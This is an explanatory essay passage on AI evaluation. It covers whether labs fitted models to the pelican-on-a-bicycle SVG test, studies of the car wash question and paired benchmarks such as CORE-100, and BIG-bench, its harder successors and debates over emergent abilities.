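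Willison quoted a denial from Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI: "we do not hill climb on svg art". Hill-climbing on a test means repeatedly adjusting a model to raise its score. The denial covers all SVG art, not only pelicans, but outsiders cannot check it, and it applies to one company at one time.

The argument from awful drawings held for only three months. When Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, Jeff Dean, who leads Google's work on Gemini, posted a video of an animated pelican on a bicycle. The video also showed a frog on a penny-farthing, a giraffe in a tiny car, an ostrich on roller skates and a dachshund driving a stretch limousine. Google chose what went into the video, so it was not a fair test, but the other animals are evidence against the idea that Google had trained on pelicans alone. Willison said in his May talk that perhaps the laboratories had been paying attention after all.

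He carried out his threat in April, when the laptop model's success made him slightly suspicious. He used one of his few secret prompts, a flamingo riding a unicycle, and the laptop model beat Claude again. That is some evidence against narrow training on pelicans. However, he published the prompt with the result, so it can no longer serve as a private test.

One drawing from each model is very little evidence, and a flamingo on a unicycle may simply be easier to draw than a pelican on a bicycle. *Pelican-bicycle alternatives* (2026), a gallery paid for by Tom Gally, uses 30 more varied prompts, such as a starfish driving a bulldozer and an octopus operating a pipe organ. It gives a good idea of which models can draw in SVG at all. To detect fitting, someone had to score the pelican task and similar tasks in the same way and allow for how hard each one is.

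### Castillo's 48 combinations

In *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Castillo (2026) did this in July 2026 for about $80. He combined eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat). That made 48 prompts, worded almost exactly like Willison's. Seven models, each from a different lab, drew every combination three times, producing 1,008 images.

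Another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, rated each image from 1 to 5 on the animal, the vehicle and the coherence of the action, and Castillo averaged the three ratings into a single score.

Pelicans ranked sixth of the eight animals. All seven laboratories' models drew cats, whales and raccoons better than pelicans. Bicycles ranked fifth of the six vehicles, just ahead of planes, which did badly partly because some models took "plane" to mean a flat surface. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations.

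These rankings cannot settle the matter, because they also depend on how hard each subject is to draw. A model trained heavily on pelicans and bicycles could still draw them worse than a cat on a skateboard. A bicycle has many parts that must join up correctly, and the judge found at least one of them missing or disconnected in two thirds of the bicycle images.

Castillo also looked for signs that models had memorised one particular picture. All 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, which was true of no other combination. This is weak evidence of memorisation, because facing right was common throughout the images. 81 percent of all the bicycle images and 78 percent of all the pelican images faced right, and antelopes and pelicans on scooters did so in 20 cases out of 21. Other combinations also had stock details. Every flamingo on a boat came with a sun, for instance.

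### Separating the pair from its parts

If a laboratory had trained its model for Willison's prompt, the model might draw better pelicans on every vehicle, better bicycles under every animal, or a better picture only when the prompt combined a pelican with a bicycle. To separate these effects, Castillo used a *regression*, a calculation that divides each score into parts with different causes. His regression accounted for how well each laboratory's model drew overall and how hard each of the 48 combinations was, then estimated separate boosts for pelicans, bicycles and the exact pair for each laboratory.

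The boost for the pair is the hardest to picture, but a subtraction with invented scores gives the idea. Suppose that one laboratory's model gets these averages:

| | On a bicycle | On other vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Pelican | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Other animals | 3.6 | 3.6 |

For the other animals, a bicycle makes no difference. If the same were true of pelicans, the pelican on a bicycle would score 3.5, as pelicans do elsewhere. It scores 4.0, so the excess is 0.5:

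(4.0 − 3.5) − (3.6 − 3.6) = 0.5

This excess might still have an innocent cause, such as a pelican being easier to pose on a bicycle than on a skateboard. Other laboratories' models would then show an excess as well, so we calculate the same figure for every laboratory and subtract the average. If the average excess is 0.2, this laboratory has 0.3 left over, and only that part is a sign that it did something the others did not.

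In the real data, the boosts for pelicans ran from −0.11 to +0.14 points, all well within the range expected by chance. Those for bicycles ran from −0.18 for Grok 4.5 to +0.27 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. If Gemini had no real advantage on bicycles, a boost that large would turn up about 2 percent of the time. But Castillo estimated 21 boosts, three for each of seven laboratories, so about one should pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance, and Gemini's was the only one that did.

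GLM-5.2 had the largest boost on the exact pair, at +0.35, but this was also within the range expected by chance. Its pelicans had impressed Willison in June, and before running any numbers, Castillo had thought one of its pelicans on a bicycle looked slightly better than the rest. Three drawings of the pair from each laboratory are too few to tell whether this is more than coincidence. Generating more drawings with GLM-5.2 would have been a sensible next step and would have cost only a few dollars.

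In a post that reuses Castillo's title, *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Willison (2026) called the study excellent and said his own spot checks had never been nearly as careful.

### What the study cannot see

Castillo's estimates have an average margin of error of about 0.6 points, so he warns that the study would miss smaller boosts. The scale runs only from 1 to 5, so quite a lot of training could go undetected. The study would miss even a true boost of 0.6 about half the time, because random error is as likely to lower the estimate as to raise it. The study is more sensitive to a boost on all bicycles, for which each laboratory supplied 24 drawings, than to one on the exact pair.

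The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, is another weak point. Castillo did not test whether Luna would give the same image the same score twice, and if it cannot judge drawings reliably, the results are all weak evidence. Luna also comes from the same family as one of the competitors, GPT-5.6 Terra, but this matters less because a bias toward Terra's style would raise Terra's scores on all 48 combinations and cancel out in the subtraction.

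The subtraction would also cancel out the effect of anything that all seven laboratories did. If they had all trained equally on pelicans riding bicycles, the improvement would appear in the regression as the combination being easy. The pair's low rank makes heavy training of this kind unlikely, but it doesn't rule out light training.

More generally, it is hard to decide how similar the comparison tasks should be. Training a model to draw pelicans riding bicycles would probably also improve its drawings of herons riding bicycles, so a comparison with herons alone could hide the training. A very different task, such as the octopus at the organ, would benefit less, but a difference in scores might then only reflect a difference in difficulty. A grid that includes both similar and very different tasks is a good solution. Paired items and newly written matching versions of whole benchmarks are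 based on the same reasoning.

The method cannot detect training on SVG drawing in general, because this training improves every cell of the grid, so the results look the same as those of a model that is simply good. Castillo considers such training the more plausible explanation and says that Google does it openly. Google is also the only laboratory whose staff Willison knows to have worked on SVG specifically.

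*SVGen* (2025) describes an example of such training, which does not require drawings of pelicans. The researchers trained four small open models on single-colour drawings, then coloured ones, and then 60,000 examples with written-out reasoning. They then used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces answers and the training strengthens whatever earns a high reward.

### Is training on SVG fitting or progress?

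The answer depends on which ability the pelican is meant to test. If it tests drawing in code, a model that has learned to draw every animal on every vehicle has that ability, and the training was ordinary progress. But Willison's readers had mostly taken the pelican as a sign of how good a model was overall. For that purpose, the same training is fitting to the test, because it can improve the drawings without making the model better at writing software or using tools. The laptop model that beat Claude may be an example, though nobody outside Alibaba knows how the company trained it.

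Drawing with code has turned out to be a useful skill. Willison (2026) reports in *Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models* that models released in the second half of 2026 are much better at visual design than their predecessors. He had Gemini 4 Neon make a conservation poster in SVG, and because the poster was code, anyone could change its text or move its parts afterwards. He expects the same approach to work for diagrams, web pages and games.

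A better way to check the training would be to test skills related to SVG drawing, as Castillo tested prompts similar to the pelican one. A model that drew well but could not edit a drawing would have learned a narrower skill than its pictures suggest. *SVGenius* (2025) has 2,377 queries that test understanding, editing and generating SVG files. All 22 models tested did worse as the files became more complex.

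Another option is to change the file format. In November 2025 someone asked several models for the same pelican in POV-Ray, a language for describing 3D scenes, and most of them wrote files that the software could not read. Willison suspected that they had seen fewer examples of POV-Ray than of SVG in training. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra could model a pelican on a bicycle in Blender, a program for making 3D scenes, with a boardwalk, beach huts and a basket of flowers. It needed two further prompts, both vague requests to improve the picture. That result is hard to explain by practice at SVG alone.

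## The car wash question

The next famous failure was on a question with a one-word answer, which made it easier to mark than a drawing of a pelican. On 15 February 2026, a Mastodon user named Kévin told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked, "Should I walk or drive?" *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) lists the assistants as Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral. All four recommended walking, but he should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

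Other people pasted the question into chatbots and shared screenshots of the wrong answers. In *About the AI Roundtable*, Felix Wunderlich recalls that people testing the same thing got different results, and suspects that their settings or saved memories affected some answers. He works for Opper, a company that sells AI services, including a gateway to models from many developers, and he used the gateway to run a proper test.

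Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, gave each model the bare question, a choice between "walk" and "drive", and a field for its reasoning. Eleven models chose "drive" on a single run. When he asked every model ten more times, only five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and the older budget model Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. GPT-5 was right seven times, and 33 models failed all ten. So a few models could already answer reliably in the month the question became famous, which the screenshots did not show.

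Some of the passes relied on bad reasoning. On the single run, Perplexity's Sonar chose "drive" because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. On the ten later runs, it made the same argument and chose "walk" every time.

Wunderlich also had a human baseline. Rapidata, a company that collects answers from people, asked 10,000 of them the question, and 71.5 percent said "drive". Only seven of the models did better than that over ten runs.

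Opper has a commercial interest in the result, because its products help developers give models more examples and background, which Wunderlich recommends at the end. The counts are easy to check, since he published the data from every run and anyone can ask the question again. But his conclusion that the correct answer "isn't accessible" to the 33 models that always failed is wrong for at least one of them.

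### Repairing the answer with a prompt

Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed all ten of Wunderlich's runs. Jo changed the distance to 100 metres and asked it the question 20 times under each of six sets of instructions. With no instructions, it never said to drive. Telling it to act as an expert adviser made no difference. When told to set out the situation, task, action and result in that order, it was right 17 times out of 20.

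The task step seems to have made the difference. In all 17 correct answers, the model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three wrong ones it had written about getting the person there. The instructions contained no facts about cars, so the model already had the knowledge it needed, and its earlier failures did not show the limit of its ability.

The repair mostly failed inside a longer prompt. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, reports that the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 100 times out of 100 with the same short instructions. When Jo put those instructions inside an interview-coaching product's prompt of more than 60 lines, the model was right in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in six of 20 with another. The long prompt included the instruction to "lead with specifics", which encouraged the model to answer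 before reasoning. In one reply, the model began with "Short answer: Walk." and then correctly worked out that the car had to be at the car wash. Answering too early is a plausible cause of the failures, but the long prompt differed from the short one in many other ways.

Both studies asked only about a trip where driving is the right choice, so instructions that simply made the model more likely to say "drive" would have scored just as well.

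### How distance moves the answer

Someone going to the same car wash to buy a gift card should walk. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to distinguish two kinds of model that both answer "drive" to the original question. One answers "drive" because the car has to be there to be washed, and switches to "walk" for the gift card. The other has learned that "drive" is the safe answer and gives it both times.

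The researchers began with seven open models, whose published weights let anyone run them and read off the probability of each answer. They gave each prompt a score:

score = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score means the model gives "walk" a higher probability than "drive". At +2.3, "walk" is about ten times as probable as "drive", and at −2.3 the reverse is true. The scores cover 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for a trip to wash the car and a trip to get coffee. Walking to get coffee makes sense if the shop is near.

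If the need to bring the car decided the answer by itself, the car wash score would stay below zero and barely change with distance. If it were only one consideration among several, the score would start lower than the coffee score but fall with distance in much the same way. All seven models showed this second pattern. The car wash and coffee curves had similar shapes, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97, and the car wash curve was lower by 2.0 to 10.1 points on average.

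| Model | Score for coffee, 10 m away | Score for car wash, 10 m away | Shortest tested distance at which it says "drive" to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 10 m |

For Qwen3-32B, the need to wash the car lowers the score by 3.5 points at 10 metres. This effect is large, but the preference for walking is larger, so the model still answers "walk". It switches to "drive" only at 2 kilometres, when the walk is long enough. A correct answer at long distances is therefore weak evidence that a model has recognised that the car must be there. In a variant that a visitor posted on Opper's website, the car wash was 8,500 metres away. A Mistral model answered "drive" mainly because the walk would take too long, while Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the reason that the car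 had to be there.

GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models to say "drive" at the usual 100 metres. Li and colleagues argue that it gets the answer right because it only weakly prefers walking even when the trip is for coffee, so a modest shift is enough to change its answer.

The curve alone is not very strong evidence for that. The model's car wash score was below zero at every distance, as it should be, and even a person who understood the problem might feel surer about driving 100 kilometres than 10 metres. Better evidence comes from the same paper's wider set of questions, where GPT-OSS-120B got only 31.7 percent right when an object had to be at the destination. It also got only one answer in ten right on Wunderlich's test. The scores in the sweep come from immediate answers without written reasoning, so they may not predict what a model says after thinking the problem through.

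### From 500 prompts to 100 pairs

To find out how common such failures are, the team wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts, and ran each one ten times on 14 models. Each prompt has a misleading detail, such as a short distance or a low price, and an unstated requirement. In some prompts, an object has to be at the destination, as the car does at the car wash. In others, the chosen method cannot do the job, a precondition is not met, the business does not offer the service, or the user has missed a step or a closing time.

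On the 142 basic prompts where the requirement applied, the models averaged 84.2 percent accuracy. They averaged 61.5 percent on presence and 82 to 93 percent on the other four kinds of requirement. Weakening the misleading detail, for example by putting the car wash two miles away, raised accuracy from 70 to 84 percent on a matched set of scenarios. The viral question therefore reflected a real weakness, but it came from the hardest of the five kinds and made models look worse at everyday advice than they were.

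HOB also included 141 rewrites without the requirement, on which the models averaged 73.9 percent. This suggested that some models habitually chose the cautious answer, but the rewrites changed too much else to confirm it. In one, getting a car washed before a road trip became picking up a gift card for a friend's birthday, and the two versions of a scenario differed in length by ten words on average.

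The researchers therefore built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios, each in two versions. In one scenario, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the object light enough for a person to carry, which changes the best action. Five people from a pool of 22 trained annotators judged each version. A scenario qualified only if at least four of the five agreed on the best action in each version and two auditors agreed that only the intended fact had changed. Of 141 candidates, 100 made it into the test. In July 2026 the team tested ten models, asking each question seven times with two answer choices.

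### Selectivity

*Selectivity* measures how far a model's answer depends on the requirement:

selectivity = P(drive | requirement holds) − P(drive | requirement absent)

Here "drive" means the action the requirement calls for in each scenario. Claude Opus 4.6 chose it every time the requirement held and 18 percent of the time when it did not, so its selectivity is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. GPT-5.4's is 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. A model that always chooses "drive" scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that always chooses "walk" also scores 0.

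| | Says "drive" when requirement holds | Says "drive" when requirement is absent | Selectivity | Accuracy over both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 93.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 80.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 70.5% |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 93.3% |
| Imaginary model that always says "drive" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 50.0% |

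(The researchers subtracted before rounding.)

A test made only of questions like the original measures only the first column. The imaginary model gets full marks there, although its answers don't depend on the requirement. Real models get a smaller advantage of the same kind. Their score on the original kind of question exceeds their accuracy over both versions by half the difference between how often they apply a requirement that is absent and how often they miss one that is present. For Opus 4.6, that is (0.18 − 0.00) / 2 = 0.09.

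All ten models applied a requirement that wasn't there more often than they missed one that was. The usual score counts only the original kind of question, so it was too high for all of them. The largest gap was 0.11, for GPT-5.4. The score would have been about right if the models had made both errors equally often. Counting both versions also changed the ranking, moving Opus 4.6 from first to fourth and DeepSeek R1 from fifth to second. Elazar and colleagues had found a similar drop when they scored the Winograd schemas in pairs.

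Models again had the most trouble noticing presence requirements, where an object has to be at the destination. GPT-5.4 chose the right action in these scenarios only 47 percent of the time. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed the requirement every time, and two other models did so 96 percent of the time, although there were only 16 scenarios of this kind. Given these results, Li and colleagues' statement that frontier models "have not solved the car-wash problem" is too sweeping.

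Selectivity also counts the two errors equally, though one is often worse than the other. Driving 50 metres to buy a gift card wastes a little petrol, but walking to a car wash without the car defeats the purpose of the trip. Someone choosing a model for advice might reasonably prefer a cautious one that errs towards driving. Selectivity is the better measure of whether a model's answer depends on the facts.

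The human scores are probably a little too high, because the team used the same ratings to choose the scenarios. This makes it more impressive that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly above the raters.

### Testing the repairs and the graders

The team also tried three general instructions on four of the models: to think step by step, to list the conditions for reaching the goal, and to break the goal into steps or resources. Only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved selectivity, with a gain of 0.04 when DeepSeek R1 was told to break down the goal. A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable, lowered R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53. R1's accuracy hardly changed in cases where the requirement held, so a test with only those cases would not have shown the drop.

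These results do not refute Jo's. Li and colleagues used different instructions, and most of the models they tested with them had little room to improve at identifying requirements. But Jo's 85 percent would be more convincing if Sonnet 4.5, given the same instructions, still answered "walk" when the errand was to buy a gift card.

Models that grade answers can make the same mistake as the models they grade. The researchers had GPT-5.4 mark answers and told it the hidden requirement of each scenario. In versions where the requirement no longer applied, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. It made no errors on the same answers when it was given only the question, the correct answer and the response. Anyone who builds paired items and scores them with a model therefore needs separate marking instructions for each version.

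### Is the question ambiguous?

Many people blamed the question. It doesn't say where the car is, and someone with a dirty car in the driveway would hardly need to ask. A listener who assumes the question is sincere might think the car is already at the car wash, or that the person wants to buy soap there and wash the car at home. Wunderlich's test did not let models ask which was true.

*The Car Wash Test*, a blog post, replies that ordinary rules of conversation, as described by the philosopher Paul Grice, settle the matter. Unless the speaker mentions something unusual, we assume that the person is with the car, the car works and the goal is to wash it at that car wash. But Grice's rules also support the opposite view, because people rarely ask questions whose answers are obvious.

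Many of the 28.5 percent of people who answered "walk" probably saw the short distance and tapped a button, so their answers support the critics less than they seem to. Rapidata runs its surveys inside phone apps, where people answer them instead of watching an advertisement and gain nothing by being right. The trained raters for CORE-100 took more care, and the team had checked their questions for clarity. They chose the expected action in 96.5 percent of ratings when the requirement held.

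The models' answers are also evidence against the ambiguity explanation. The models that recommended walking mostly gave fuel, time and the short distance as reasons, and did not say that the car was already at the car wash. When Jo told Sonnet 4.5 that the user was at home and the car was parked in the driveway, it still recommended walking in 14 of 20 trials. Ambiguity may explain some failures, but it cannot be the main cause of these 14.

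The critics get some support from HOB's own version of the car wash question (A1-001), which failed validation for CORE-100 even after a rewrite. Raters may have disagreed about the answer, felt unsure of it or found the wording unnatural, and the problem may have been in the version without the requirement. So the failure doesn't prove that the original question is unclear, but a careful test-maker would not have relied on that question.

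### After the question became famous

By the summer of 2026, the leading models usually answered the question correctly. Opper had by then built a website where visitors can question many models at once. In Opper's *If I am 50 meters away from the car wash*, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 all answered "drive". Slightly older models were less consistent. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered "drive" in Opper's *I need to wash my car* and "walk" in another run on the site, while Grok 4.3 did the opposite. In the largest poll, Opper's *I want to wash my car*, 37 of 50 models still answered "walk", including cheaper ones such as Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

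Some of the improvement may come from contamination. In IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think*, the researcher Marina Danilevsky says the example no longer works because it has been on Reddit: "It's been learned." Claude Fable 5 called it a "classic trick question", so it may have seen the question before, although a model could also recognise the trick without having seen it. Danilevsky's colleague Chris Hay says the models that fail are usually small or have their reasoning switched off, which would also explain why the newest large models pass.

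Paired questions can help to separate these explanations, because a memorised "drive" would be wrong for the gift card errand. In one run on Opper's site, GPT-5.5 also added that walking would make sense if the user only wanted to check prices, make a booking or buy supplies. This is some evidence that the model had learned more than the one-word answer.

Models did much worse on new questions designed to make them fail. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that cannot be carried out as stated, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, filling an electric car at a petrol station or paying with a photograph of banknotes. Each request also includes numbers that make it look like a calculation problem. A model passes only if it points out the problem and does not provide a plan. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 54.8 percent, GPT-5.5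 scored 45.5 percent, and eight models scored below 30 percent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since the paper came out in July 2026, so these figures are probably out of date for the best systems.

The scores were also low partly because the team used a form of adversarial filtering. It repeatedly rewrote its prompts to hide the problem better and kept those that made a strong model fail.

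The paper is more useful for its account of how the models failed. GLM-5.1 noticed the problem and refused on 27 percent of the prompts, but on 44 percent it noticed the problem and went along with the request anyway. When Wu and colleagues took cases of this second kind from four models and asked about the relevant fact by itself, more than 90 percent of the new responses were correct. They conclude that the models have the necessary knowledge but fail to apply it, which fits Jo's results. But the models had already noticed the problem in these cases, so it is not surprising that they knew the fact. The follow-up doesn't show whether a model also knows the fact when it never mentions the problem, as in 31 percent of Opus 4.7's answers.

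When the team told two models to check first whether the task was possible, both scored higher. But every prompt in the set contains an impossible request, so a model that objected to everything would get full marks.

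## BIG-bench and the attempt to collect hard tasks at scale

In 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American group that campaigns for civil liberties online, began a public record of what AI could and could not do. At the launch, EFF said it wanted to know which kinds of AI would need attention for legal, political and safety reasons. It also wanted to track the many problems still so hard that nobody had made good datasets for them.

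*Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) listed problems, ways of measuring progress on each, and published scores. The list could include problems that no one yet knew how to measure. Its entries included learning an important fact from a single example and recognising when an answer is uncertain. Eckersley and Nasser called writing programs from plain descriptions "a very unsolved problem". Another entry was to build a single system that could solve every other solved problem on the list.

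Nobody has updated the list since 2017. Keeping it current meant reading papers, entering results and repairing the scripts that copied scores from other websites, and the project relied on volunteers for much of this. A neglected list of failures becomes misleading because a problem stays marked as unsolved until someone checks it again. Problems without datasets were the hardest to track because Eckersley and Nasser collected scores published by other people, and these problems had no test to score.

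### Two hundred tasks from 450 authors

The organisers of the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark, or BIG-bench, wanted tasks that they believed were beyond the language models of the time, and they asked contributors for the tests themselves so that anyone with a new model could run them. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), anyone could submit a task. Contributors had to explain why the ability was worth measuring, and reviewers judged each task on ten criteria.

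When the organisers published their paper in 2022, 450 authors from 132 institutions had contributed 204 tasks, on subjects from physics and software to social bias. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that a team of experts worked through all the tasks to check the questions and provide a human baseline. The organisers put the tasks on a common scale, with 0 for poor performance and 100 for very good. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the best models averaged less than 20 in the first results, while human experts would be expected to score close to 100.

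*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) sorted BIG-bench tasks by how scores changed as models grew. On 67 tasks, models did no better than chance up to a certain size, and larger ones did much better. On another 45, no model beat chance. These included sudoku, finding a checkmate in one move, and tracking objects that people swap.

### BIG-Bench Hard and its replacement

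Another group picked out 23 tasks that models still failed and called them BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists the selection rules. The group dropped any task on which the best reported model beat the average human rater, and any task that had no human scores, had fewer than 103 examples or was awkward to mark.

Many of these failures disappeared within the year. The original testers had asked the models for answers directly. *Reactor Mk.1 performances* (2024) recounts that when researchers showed the models worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, Google's PaLM beat the average rater on 10 of the 23 tasks and OpenAI's Codex on 17. The earlier scores had therefore understated what 2022 models could do on many of the tasks.

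By early 2025 the best models averaged over 90 percent on BBH, and developers had stopped reporting it. Six of its 23 tasks, including multi-step arithmetic and the swapped objects, were among the 45 on which Wei and colleagues had found no model above chance. A model at chance on all six could not average above 90 percent, so models had learned to do at least some of them in under three years.

BBH was also easier than it looked. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, point out that eight of the tasks had only two possible answers, so a model could score well by guessing. Some tasks also had shortcuts. In a task about recognising shapes from drawing commands, the answer was "triangle" whenever the commands contained exactly three straight lines.

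BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH) replaced each task in BIG-Bench Hard with a harder one that tests a similar skill. The researchers revised each new task until two Google models both scored below 70 percent on it, a mild form of adversarial filtering. One old task asked whether expressions such as "(not True) or False" are true. Making the expressions longer did not make the task hard enough, because one of the models turned them into a line of Python code. The researchers then replaced some instances of "True" with sentences such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", which Python cannot evaluate.

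The table gives some of the scores from February 2025, in percent. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini are reasoning models, and GPT-4o is not.

| | GPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 | o3-mini (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects in a long list | 6.5 | 76.5 | 90.0 |
| Multi-step arithmetic with invented operations | 5.5 | 46.5 | 73.0 |
| Finding a meeting time across calendars | 0.0 | 0.0 | 68.5 |
| Judging causes | 54.0 | 54.5 | 54.0 |
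| Recognising sarcasm | 38.5 | 28.5 | 24.0 |
| Ordinary average of all 23 tasks | 23 | 35 | 54 |
| Official BBEH score | 6.0 | 6.8 | 44.8 |

The official score is a *harmonic mean*, an average that gives great weight to the lowest results. Kazemi and colleagues chose it to reward models that are competent at everything. Under their formula, a model with 80 percent on one task and zero on another would score about 2. The official score is therefore a poor early warning. R1 was far better than GPT-4o at counting and arithmetic, but its score was almost the same because it still got zero on two tasks. o3-mini had no zeros, so its score was more than six times as high.

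The best non-reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 9.8. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) still uses BBEH as a hard test and calls the strongest models' scores modest. That is probably no longer true of the best models of late 2026, which are much better at reasoning than o3-mini was.

### Can a task that every model fails give any warning?

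Wei and colleagues plotted scores against the computing power used in training. On a BIG-bench test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero. The score jumped at the version with 13 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). Google's LaMDA made a similar jump, but only at 68 billion. Wei and colleagues call an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and they argue that nobody can predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. If they are right, researchers can't tell from a near-zero score whether a larger model will soon succeed.

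Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the way researchers score answers can create the jumps. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) calls this the "mirage" hypothesis. Suppose, for example, that a task has ten steps and one mistake ruins the answer. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the task |
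|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.65 | 1.3% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

The model improves by the same amount from each row to the next, but on an all-or-nothing test the first improvement barely shows and the last looks like a breakthrough.

A pass mark can have this effect even when there is only one step. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a skill that grows smoothly with model size while the test reports only whether it exceeds a threshold. Multiple-choice questions can have the same effect. If a model always picks the option it considers most likely, its probability for the right answer can rise from 5 to 45 percent without changing its score, as long as one wrong answer stays at 50 percent.

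Short tests hide even more, because a model that completes 11 percent of tasks has about a one in ten chance of scoring zero on 20 questions. If it does, the tester cannot distinguish it from a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts, although the first model may need only one modest improvement to reach 60 percent.

The reason a model fails is also easy to misread. On a test of word meanings called Word in Context, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a different kind of model. Google later trained a much larger version of PaLM, which beat chance without that change.

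### Finer measures

Partial credit is the simplest remedy. If each correct step earned a point, the score in the ten-step example would rise steadily from 50 to 95 percent. But somebody has to be able to mark the steps, and the score can overstate a model's ability, since a model that gets 80 percent of the steps right still fails the whole task about nine times in ten.

Wei and colleagues tried BIG-bench's partial-credit measures on three tasks, and the jumps remained. Most of these measures compare the wording of an answer with the wording of the correct one, which poorly reflects how much of a calculation was right. A stronger objection from Wei and colleagues is that jumps also occur on multiple-choice tasks, where there are no partly correct answers to reward.

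Another approach is to look at the probability a model gives to the right answer. Wei and colleagues measured this on six of the tasks with jumps, using *cross-entropy loss*, which falls as that probability rises. The loss fell even among small models whose scores were stuck near chance. On the three multiple-choice tasks, however, it fell for the wrong answers as well, and the two losses diverged only at about the model size where the scores jumped. Comparing the probabilities of right and wrong answers is therefore a better test than tracking the right answer alone, but it may give little notice of a jump.

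*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found jumps that finer scoring did not remove. The researchers tested models at many points during training on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and on a second exam-style test. They recorded accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities. With four options, a model that gives each 25 percent scores 0.75, and one certain of the right answer scores 0. All three measures began to improve only after the model's general loss in predicting text had fallen below a certain level.

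This is good evidence against the view that every jump is an artefact of scoring. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly concludes that the choice of measure explains some jumps but not all. The finding also suggests another kind of warning, because developers can often predict a model's general loss before they train it. But they also need to know the loss at which the ability appears, which they learn only after some model has acquired it.

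If answers can be checked automatically, testers can give a model many more attempts. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) samples answers to a question until one or two are right, then estimates the pass rate from the number of tries. In the ten-step example, a model that gets half the steps right would need about a thousand attempts per success, and the tester would see that number fall to about 75 if the model improved to 65 percent. The method does not suit multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses will soon be right by luck.

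OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of this kind. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI predicted how often it would solve problems in a programming test, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The predictions were accurate for most groups of problems. But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and fitted its formula only to those that every smaller model had solved at least once, because very low pass rates are "difficult or impossible to estimate". The forecast therefore shows that rare successes are useful for prediction, but it isn't evidence about tasks that the smaller models never solve.

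For tasks on which models still score at chance, the best option may be to train a weaker model on the task itself. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) found that such training makes the jump in performance appear in less capable models, and that more training examples shift it to even less capable ones. By varying the number of examples, the researchers could estimate when a future model would score above chance without that training. This is a strong form of elicitation, and it gives forecasters a curve to extrapolate where they would otherwise have only failures.

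Results on BIG-bench are generally predictable, but this doesn't mean that results on its hardest tasks are too. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) trained a program on the BIG-bench results of 51 models. It explained more than 95 percent of the variation in results held out from training, and did nearly as well on tasks where scores jumped. But when they withheld whole families of models and whole tasks, the figure fell to 86 percent. They had also excluded every task on which all models scored zero.

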